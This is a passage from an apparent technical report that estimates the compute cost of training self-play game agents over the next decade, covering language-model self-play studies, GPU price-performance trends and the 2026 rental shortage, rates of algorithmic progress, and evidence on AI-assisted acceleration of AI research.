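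For a new game, the best evidence is a series of smaller training runs on the game itself. Runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute add 11% to the total. Fitting a scaling law to the two smaller runs and checking it against the largest of the three shows whether the law holds in that game. The resulting estimate applies to the methods used in those runs, so any later algorithmic savings should be counted from the date of the runs.

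### Starting from a language model

All of these agents began with random play. Some researchers now start self-play from a pretrained language model instead. The model reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and gives its move. The reward depends on the result of the game. The researchers usually aim to improve the model's general reasoning, using the games as practice problems that need no human answers.

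Each move takes a lot of compute because the network is large and runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a 16,384-token response from a model with 4 billion parameters takes 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice what AlphaGo Zero used for a move with 1,600 simulations, and about 50,000 times what Ataraxos's move network uses.

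In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest budget among these studies. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games and checked each by having a second model program the same rules independently. With three existing games, these gave 336 variants. They trained each model first to imitate a larger model's games and reasoning (distillation), and then by self-play.

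Their twelve self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 760 each, on GPUs with the specifications of an H100. At the $2.60 per GPU-hour assumed for Ataraxos, one run costs about $2,000. Each run trained on only 25,600 decisions, or 107 GPU-seconds per decision, about half a million times as much as Ataraxos used per training example. Even if every response had reached the maximum length, the arithmetic for those decisions would have taken only about 1% of what the GPUs could compute in that time at peak speed. Either utilisation was very low or the runs generated many decisions that they did not train on.

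The whole study took about 14,000 GPU-hours, so a single self-play run accounts for 5% of it. The itemised total does not list the games played by the larger model or the use of OpenAI's GPT-5 to design the new games.

The run also relies on the compute used for pretraining. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, training a model with 4 billion parameters on an assumed 10 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. At peak speed, 760 H100-hours would add about 1% to that. An estimate of a developer's own spending can leave pretraining out, because the developer can download an open model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 at no charge and pay only for the self-play. A comparison of the compute needed to reach equal strength has to include pretraining, or at least a share of it, since many other projects use the same model.

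Two other studies started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used just three games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the compute needed for a language model to play games. Small networks with tree search played instead, and the language model learned from written records of their searches.

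| Study | Who played the training games | Reported training budget | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The language model | 400 steps of 128 samples on eight H100s | 34.0 → 44.5 on eight tests |
| Li and colleagues | A larger model, then the language model | About 23 GPU-hours for distillation and 760 for self-play, averaged over all models | 45.5 → 62.5 → 64.9 on 13 tests |
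| Molfetta and colleagues | Small networks with search | 50 simulations per recorded position | 24.1 → 36.6 on six mathematics tests |

The scores come from different sets of tests, so only the gains within each row are meaningful.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

None of the tests in the table are games, so some of what the models learned clearly transfers. How much transfers depends on the model. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, two Qwen3 models gained about 10 points each, but a Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2. The larger gains may partly reflect untuned models learning to use knowledge they already had.

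Self-play also produced only a small part of the improvement that Li and colleagues report. Of the 19.4 points that the 4-billion-parameter model gained, 17.0 came from distillation and 2.4 from self-play. On the three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Distillation gained over 200 times as many points per GPU-hour as self-play, not counting the compute used for the larger model's games.

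The written reasoning mattered more than the moves. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the distillation data and kept the moves, the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 28.8, well below where it started. The full game data produced the largest gains in logic and in tracking changing situations, and the smallest in factual knowledge. With the amount of data fixed, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

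Games were better training material than the same amount of ordinary reasoning problems on three of the four models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points, but on the fourth, Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems were better by 5.8 points. *Stratagem* (2026), which uses the same three games as Liu and colleagues, treats skills that stay tied to one game as a weakness of plain self-play. It gives extra reward for reasoning that looks general, which requires running another language model to judge a sample of the games.

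Transfer to unfamiliar games is more limited. Molfetta and colleagues' model raised its win rate in games it had not trained on from 15% to 45%. The language-model runs described here also used small games and did not aim for expert play, so the $2,000 paid for a modest gain in reasoning can't be used to estimate the cost of mastering StarCraft.

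## Projecting the price of hardware

A ten-year cost forecast requires an estimate of the future price of computing. Moore's law doesn't provide one because it describes only the number of transistors on a chip. The amount of computing a dollar buys also depends on how much arithmetic those transistors do each second, how many bits each number uses, how much of the hardware's peak speed a program achieves, and what sellers charge.

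Performance per dollar has grown faster than transistor count in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The GB300 of 2025 has about 208 billion transistors, 14 times as many as the P100 of 2016. Epoch AI estimates that it has roughly 200 times the P100's performance at about 5.5 times the price, after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, whereas doubling every two years would have given a factor of 23 over those nine years. Much of the extra performance came from tensor cores, circuits built to multiply matrices, and from shorter number formats.

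### What the price series measure

Epoch AI's latest series covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. It defines performance as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. Performance per dollar of purchase price rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3), probably faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

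Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, took over the market. The fitted rate is sensitive to the timing of that jump. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in 2.75 years, or 40% a year, which means it doubled every 2.1 years.

The series also counts the GB300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300's peak speed is three times as high at 4 bits as at 8, compared with twice as high for the GB200. The two chips are equally fast at 8 or 16 bits, so the GB300, which is newer and more expensive, provides less computation per dollar for programs that don't use 4-bit numbers. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead lowers the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

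Older series show slower growth. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) covers leading data-centre GPUs. According to Epoch AI, it prices each chip at an eighth of the cost of a complete eight-GPU server, so it includes server hardware that the newer series leaves out. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, although modern training mostly uses shorter formats. Carey quotes an AI Impacts estimate that 32-bit performance per dollar had been doubling every 3.7 years, with no sign of slowing by early 2017.

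| Series | What it measures | Doubling time | Compared with two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | Peak performance per dollar, adjusted for number format | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | Probably faster |
| Epoch AI, 91 GPUs | Peak 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.3 years | Slower |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | Peak speed per dollar | 2.5 years | Slower |
| Rahman, data-centre GPUs | Performance per dollar, including a share of the server | About 2.6 years | Slower |
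| Epoch AI, top GPUs | Peak speed per dollar | 2.95 years | Slower |
| Carey, figures to early 2017 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 3.7 years | Slower |

All of these use peak speeds and purchase prices. They don't show what a self-play program achieves or what a renter pays.

### Gains from shorter numbers

Halving the number of bits per value roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, for a gain of about eightfold. Spread over a decade, that gain would add 23% a year to the growth rate, but it can't be repeated in the next decade because there is little room to go below 4 bits.

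A forecast should therefore start from the trend for a fixed number format. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit chip speed grew 36% a year, with further gains from shorter formats and tensor cores. This trend doesn't account for price. The forecast should include any saving from shorter formats as a separate, one-time factor, and only if the starting run didn't already use them. AlphaZero's first-generation TPUs already used 8-bit integers, so a forecast that starts from AlphaZero can't count the move to 8 bits as a further saving.

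Search-based self-play is well suited to 8-bit arithmetic, because almost all its compute goes to evaluating positions, and evaluation tolerates rounding better than learning does. But Braun gained much less than the theoretical twofold speedup. In tests under the conditions of a real run, 8-bit arithmetic made evaluation 14% faster for the smaller chess network and 39% faster for the larger one. Some layers had to stay in longer formats, and converting between formats takes time.

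The network also had to be redesigned, because when Braun converted an ordinary trained network to 8 bits, it kept the same first-choice move in only 13–26% of positions. The final design capped the values passed between layers and simulated the rounding during training. A more efficient 16-bit program ran 1.86 times as fast as the one it replaced, which was a larger gain than shorter numbers gave.

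Agents that play without search have less to gain from lower-precision arithmetic. Learning took about 42% of Ataraxos's arithmetic, and both Ataraxos and Braun's system still learned in 16-bit. If 8-bit arithmetic made Ataraxos's play 39% faster and left its learning unchanged, total computing time would fall by only about 16%. AlphaZero, KataGo, Ataraxos and Braun's system all used 8 bits or more, so any saving from 4-bit self-play is speculative.

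### From rental prices to FLOP per dollar

With 3,600 seconds in an hour, a rental price converts as follows:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per hour.

The table uses 16-bit peak speeds. The 30% utilisation is an assumption that makes the rows comparable, and many self-play programs achieve less.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP per dollar at peak | FLOP per dollar at 30% |
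|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud TPU (four chips), 2018 | $6.50 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| H100, 2025 | $2–3 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2–1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6–5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, September 2026 | $3.28 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200, September 2026 | $6.75 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| RTX 4070 SUPER, 2026 | $0.09 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

A dollar of rent bought 12 to 18 times as much computing on an H100 in 2025 as on a TPU in 2018, which is a doubling every 1.7 to 2 years. If the comparison ends in September 2026 instead, a dollar buys 11 times as much after eight and a half years, which is a doubling every 2.5 years. Both comparisons end with the H100, so the slower rate comes entirely from the extra time and the higher rent.

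The consumer card gives about five times as many FLOP per dollar as an H100 did in September 2026. Its rent of 9 cents an hour is an eighth of the rent for Braun's whole machine, so it includes the CPUs. Switching to such cards saves money only once, and only for some projects. Braun's small network fits on one card, but a network spread over many chips needs the fast connections of a data centre. The rent may also not fall much further. At 220 watts and $0.15 per kWh, electricity alone would cost 3.3 cents an hour, more than a third of the rent.

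### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many investors had expected prices to fall as Blackwell chips arrived, but AI coding agents and video generation increased demand, and AI laboratories renewed their contracts for old chips.

Memory made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some rental companies delayed or cancelled new installations. Chips can therefore keep improving while the price of using them rises.

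Rents rose further later in the year, though by how much depends on the index:

- 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports an H100 price of $3.28 an hour in September, up 22% in a month, on the trading platform Ornn.
- EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that figure for actual transactions in mid-October, against a median of $3.53 in advertisements.
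- IntuitionLabs found in October that the provider Lambda listed H100s at $3.99, up from $2.99 in 2025, and that Amazon charged $6.88 on demand.
- 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported in November that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year.

In October 2026, an hour on the same chip could cost anywhere from $2.74 to $6.88, a factor of 2.5. At the Moore's law rate, prices would take more than two and a half years to fall by that much. A forecaster should use transaction prices where possible and never measure a trend by comparing one provider's advertised price with another's contract price.

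Not all rents rose. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks median advertised prices for three groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of that rise may reflect the addition of new, more expensive models to the listings. The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and 星島日報 cites a view that the rise in H100 rents may reflect tighter credit as well as demand for computing.

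A forecaster who assumed in late 2025 that H100 rents would halve every two years would have expected them to fall 29% over the next year. With a 60% rise instead, the bill would have been 2.3 times the forecast. Epoch AI's 49% trend can't show such a rise in rents, because it uses purchase prices and ends in 2025.

An error of that size matters less over ten years, provided the shortage ends. If the shortage lasted all ten years, it would reduce a 32-fold fall in price to a 14-fold one. The opposite mistake is to start from a shortage price and then count the return to normal prices as technical progress. Starting from an average price over several years avoids both mistakes. Epoch AI found that GPU prices typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 even before 2026.

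### Will the improvement slow down?

The cost of electricity limits how far the price of computing can fall. If energy efficiency stopped improving, cheaper chips would eventually make little difference to the total cost. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full speed, which costs about 11 cents an hour at $0.15 per kWh, or 4% of a $2.60 hourly rental price. If every other cost fell 32-fold and energy use per operation stayed the same, the total would fall only 14-fold.

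Energy efficiency has so far kept pace with the fall in hardware prices. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that it doubles every two years. If that continues, energy costs won't prevent a 32-fold fall in the price of compute within the decade. Cheap consumer cards are closer to the minimum price set by energy costs, because electricity already makes up so much of the price of computing on them.

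Manufacturing costs could be a more immediate problem, because price-performance improves only if chip performance rises faster than chip prices. In early 2023, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, while in late 2024 the GB200 offered 91% more than the H100. Another generation like the H100 would sharply lower the average rate of improvement.

Chip prices also include large profit margins, which competition could reduce. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU is priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. An outside customer wouldn't get the whole saving, and lower margins could provide only a one-time price reduction.

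Another concern is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. If arithmetic gets faster and fetching doesn't, the chip spends more of its time waiting, and utilisation falls. Renters already pay more for better memory. In September the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory, rented for $4.56 an hour, 39% more than the H100.

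Memory bandwidth limits small self-play networks less than it limits language models. Braun's program evaluates up to 320 chess positions at once, and a convolutional layer uses the same parameters on all 64 squares, so the chip can use each parameter about 20,000 times after fetching it once. A language model writing a reply uses most of its parameters only once per word or part of a word for each user. In self-play with small networks, the CPUs that run the search are more likely to be the bottleneck, so self-play may not speed up as much as the GPUs do.

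Better software and system design can also raise the speed programs actually achieve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That result is for language models, and self-play programs would need their own improvements.

Growing production is the other main reason to expect prices to keep falling. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, and manufacturing costs usually fall as output grows. But demand can grow even faster, as it did in 2026. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so new supply can lag well behind a surge in demand. This delay can explain a few years of high rents, but not a permanently slower fall in prices.

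### Three rates over ten years

Small differences in the doubling time compound into large differences in cost. The last column shows what a run that costs $1 million today would cost in ten years if its compute and utilisation stayed the same.

| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Annual growth | Ten-year gain | Cost of a $1 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | $31,000 |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 16-fold | $62,500 |
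| 3.5 years | 22% | 7-fold | $138,000 |

The rise in performance per dollar between 2023 and 2025 and rental prices up to 2025 support the two-year rate. Further generations as good as the GB200 would strengthen the case, especially if they were also faster at 8 and 16 bits. The case would also be stronger if outside customers could get specialised chips at close to what Google pays.

The 2.5-year rate fits the longest record, Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, and roughly matches the data-centre series that includes servers. Rental prices from 2018 to September 2026 give the same rate, although that period ends during a shortage.

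The main evidence for the 3.5-year rate is the slow progress before 2017 that Carey cites and the small improvement from the A100 to the H100. This rate would become more likely if memory stayed expensive, energy efficiency stalled, or new chips improved mainly at 4-bit arithmetic that self-play couldn't use.

Extending Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for ten years would give a 54-fold gain, and the ends of its 90% interval would give 22-fold and 159-fold. That interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting three years of data, which included one major change of hardware generation, so it isn't a 90% interval for the next decade.

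The best central estimate for self-play is that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, with two years as the fast case and 3.5 years as the slow case. At the central rate, falling hardware prices alone would let a dollar buy 16 times as much compute after ten years, half the gain in the Moore's law baseline. Algorithms and better utilisation would have to supply another factor of two to match that baseline.

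## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

Comparing two programs shows how large a saving in compute can be, but a ten-year forecast also depends on how often savings of that size occur. KataGo trained with roughly a tenth of the compute of the most efficient earlier replication of AlphaZero, and it appeared within two years of AlphaZero. Treated as a yearly rate, that saving would compound to a factor of ten billion in a decade. The compute needed to train AlphaZero at chess would then fall from 10²² FLOP to 10¹², enough for about 330 evaluations by its network, or less than half the search for one move.

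Fitting a rate to many systems avoids this mistake because it includes the years of slow progress between breakthroughs. But most of the long data series come from fields other than self-play, so a forecaster still needs the individual game comparisons to check whether a rate taken from another field is plausible.

### Fitting a rate to many systems

The simplest method extends the equal-strength comparison to a long series of systems. Take the lowest training compute for each date and fit

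C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t ÷ T),

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start and T is the time in which the requirement halves. Halving the compute is the same as doubling compute efficiency, so T is also the efficiency doubling time. With only two systems, T is the time between them divided by log₂ of the saving. A 44-fold saving over 84 months, for example, gives 84 ÷ 5.46, or about 15 months.

This method needs old and new systems that reached the same level. A second method can compare a weak old system with a strong new one. It uses a scaling law in which performance depends on "effective compute", the actual compute multiplied by 2^(t ÷ T), and finds the T that best fits all the results. The usual version assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs.

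### Less play on Atari and control tasks

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, applied the first method to reinforcement learning, but measured frames of play instead of compute. Dorner used training curves from published papers to find how many frames each agent needed to reach a fixed score. Dorner then recorded the best sample efficiency so far at each paper's publication date, even if that paper set no record, and fitted an exponential to these values. A long period without improvement therefore lowers the fitted rate.

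Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months for the median score on 57 Atari games, depending on which older agent's score set the target. On tasks in which an agent controls a simulated body, sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received the body's position and speed as numbers, and every 4 to 9 months when the agent learned from images.

An agent that needs less play doesn't necessarily need less compute. Researchers made one Atari agent, Rainbow, more than ten times as sample-efficient, largely by updating its network more often for each frame of play. Dorner says this kind of tuning can increase compute per frame by up to 32 times. If an agent needs a tenth of the frames but 32 times the compute for each, its training compute rises by a factor of 3.2. Most of the improvements in the study required much less compute, but Dorner did not measure how total compute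 changed.

The fastest rates can't last long either. If the trend for one walking task continued, an agent would learn the task from a single frame within six and a half years. Dorner also suspects that some of the progress came from researchers starting to tune their agents for sample efficiency, which gives large gains at first and smaller ones later. These rates are useful for tasks where experience is hard to collect, such as robotics, but a forecast of training compute should not use them directly.

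### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image classifiers, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system. The compute required fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

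The best of the later networks, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. At a higher level of accuracy, the compute needed fell tenfold in four years, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. Hernandez and Brown were surprised that this was so close to the rate at the lower level, because they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the level they chose.

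The size of the saving is less certain than it looks when given as a single figure. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but was already within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Reducing the size of the updates more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold. But even a 30-fold saving gives a doubling time of 17 months, because a moderate error in the total has little effect on a rate fitted over seven years, though it would matter much more in a comparison covering one year.

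### Vision and language since 2022

Later studies used the second method and found faster progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly three each year.

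Such series are hard to extend because models soon reach the top score on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting models and tests on a single scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different tests. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them.

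In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned what the fast language rate means by trying to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10, so the combined factor was under 100.

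Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language network, to transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so the switch can save little compute in a small run but an enormous amount in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of 6,930 when they included such effects. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another possible example. In 2022, developers corrected a mistake in how they balanced network size against training data. They may not have corrected it sooner because it made little difference until runs became huge.

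Self-play runs are small compared with language model training runs, so the small-scale figure is more relevant. A 100-fold gain in eleven years is a doubling every 20 months, and the true small-scale gain was lower.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gains differently. They took a public recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months. Better recipes alone doubled efficiency only every 38 months.

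A self-play agent that starts from random play uses no human text, so better filtering of web pages doesn't help it. It can still improve the games it generates, as KataGo and Ataraxos did. The budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is also within a factor of ten of Braun's chess run, so the 38-month figure is a reasonable indication of how slowly network design can progress at this scale. Patel and Han caution that the recipes may have contributed mainly by making much larger runs possible, an effect their small experiments could not measure.

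### What the games themselves show

The self-play comparison covering the longest period is between AlphaZero's chess run of 2017 and Braun's of 2026. Braun's run used 125 to 200 times less compute, which implies that compute efficiency doubled every 14 to 15 months over almost nine years. But AlphaZero was probably the stronger program, which would make the true rate slower. If AlphaZero had reached the level of Braun's program a quarter of the way through its training, the saving would be 31- to 50-fold and the doubling time 19 to 21 months.

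Stockfish, which has been developed continuously, provides a rough check on the rate of algorithmic progress. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that Stockfish gained about 675 Elo on fixed hardware between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. Braun found that doubling the search added about 81 Elo. If Stockfish gained the same from each doubling, its software improvements were worth a doubling of search every 19 months, or more often if it gained less. This is progress in playing, not training, and it includes faster code as well as better algorithms.

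| Series | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Dorner, Atari | Amount of play | 10–18 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | Training compute | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | Training compute | 9 months (4–25) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, language | Training compute | 8 months (5–14) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small language models | Training compute | Over 20 months |
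| Patel and Han, small language models | Training compute, from recipes and text | 13 months |
| The same study | Training compute, from recipes alone | 38 months |
| AlphaZero to Braun, chess | Training compute, not at equal strength | At best 14–15 months |
| Stockfish, chess | Search during play | About 19 months |

### Is there enough evidence from games?

Very few comparisons exist for games, and Hernandez and Brown's figures for Go and Dota 2 are too unreliable to help. No study has retrained many self-play programs to a common strength, as they did for image classifiers. The evidence from games can therefore rule out extreme rates but can't show whether 16 or 24 months is more accurate.

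The tasks with good data are also the ones where researchers made progress. Hernandez and Brown write that all their tasks had received heavy investment and showed large, widely recognised gains. They also describe Katja Grace's 2013 review of decades of progress in chess, Go and several other problems. Grace found that better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, and suggested treating even that as optimistic. If hardware doubles every two years, this means algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to four years.

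One reply is that forecasters usually choose games that people care about, so their games are selected in much the same way, but a game may not stay popular with researchers for ten years. Even a rate of progress that has held for two decades can fall sharply. Software for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation used in scheduling and logistics, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. According to METR, the four annual releases of the leading program, Gurobi, from 2022 to 2025 brought a total speedup of only about 1.4 times, a doubling every eight years. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large slowdown.

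Progress also tends to be unusually fast just after a first success, because the first team is only trying to reach the goal and later teams remove what turned out to be unnecessary. Most of the saving between the Stratego agents DeepNash and Ataraxos came from better algorithms, which implies that algorithmic efficiency doubled every five or six months. In a public contest to train an image classifier cheaply, the best price fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in about a year, although part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and better use of it.

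The long chess comparison also includes such early gains. If chess, like Go, had its first tenfold saving by 2019, the remaining factor of 12 to 20 took about seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 20 to 24 months. A forecaster who starts from a first success can assume one early saving of perhaps tenfold, then use the slower rate. A forecaster who starts from a program whose training compute other teams have already cut substantially should leave out the early saving.

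By contrast, Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest algorithmic gains come before a task's first success, when measurements can't detect them. For example, scaling up DeepMind's early Atari agent until it played Go at AlphaGo's level could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. This is a good reason to think the measured rates understate progress in AI as a whole, but it doesn't justify a faster rate for a level of play that some program has already reached.

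### Borrowing a rate from another field

Some of the techniques behind the gains in vision work equally well in games. Hernandez and Brown credit much of the 44-fold saving to residual connections, which let information skip past layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a convenient range. But AlphaGo Zero's network already had both, so a forecast that starts from AlphaZero and applies the full rate for 2012 to 2019 counts those savings twice.

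The paper's figures for using a trained network suit search-based self-play better, because nearly all of an AlphaZero-type run consists of evaluating positions. Hernandez and Brown found that the arithmetic needed to classify one image at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. At the higher accuracy, it fell tenfold in three and a half years, a doubling time of 13 months. Both estimates rest on few data points, and part of the gain again came from techniques that AlphaZero already used.

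The eight-month halving time for language models depends on scale, which is a stronger reason not to use it here. Over ten years it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 33,000, but much of the gain behind it appears only in runs far larger than most self-play runs. A rate close to the full language figure may be justified if a project trains a large transformer on a complex game or starts from a pretrained language model, provided the forecast counts pretraining compute.

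Past progress also relied on growing resources. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think that rising investment was probably important for keeping up the pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes the dependence explicit:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

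Progress would be 2.8 times slower with the same number of researchers and a tenth of the compute for experiments. Language-model laboratories have far more researchers and compute than anyone working on board games, which is another reason to expect slower progress in games. But self-play experiments get cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, so a constant budget pays for more of them every year. At $43 a run, 1,000 repetitions of Braun's final run would cost $43,000.

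### Will AI systems speed up the research?

AI systems now write a large share of the code used in AI research, so rates of algorithmic progress from the years when people wrote all of it could be too low. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In an analysis of that report listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone have probably made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. METR (2026) also cites two reports with self-reported gains of about fourfold and twofold, both of which urge caution.

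When researchers work faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor because experiments still need compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour without adding compute makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 2.1 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this,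 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Two critics accept that progress accelerated but doubt that AI assistance was the main cause. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The 2024 acceleration coincided with the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and Anthropic may have had the same gain a year later. If so, the speedup was a single step and may not be repeated.

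A second line of evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI released figures for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

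This doesn't show that algorithms improved seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model with more compute, and the fit relates loss to release dates, not to compute. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with much more compute. The earlier figures fit this account, since loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz also mentions that there was little test data and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the figures.

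Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to self-play because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and an ordinary self-play agent learns only by reinforcement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

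Public records of algorithmic efficiency had not clearly accelerated by August 2026. METR examined seven series, including Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time in that contest has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and AI systems receive credit for five of the improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. In Stockfish, a language model receives credit for one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries private, and models have become much stronger since August, so the lack of acceleration in these records is only weak evidence about the next ten years.

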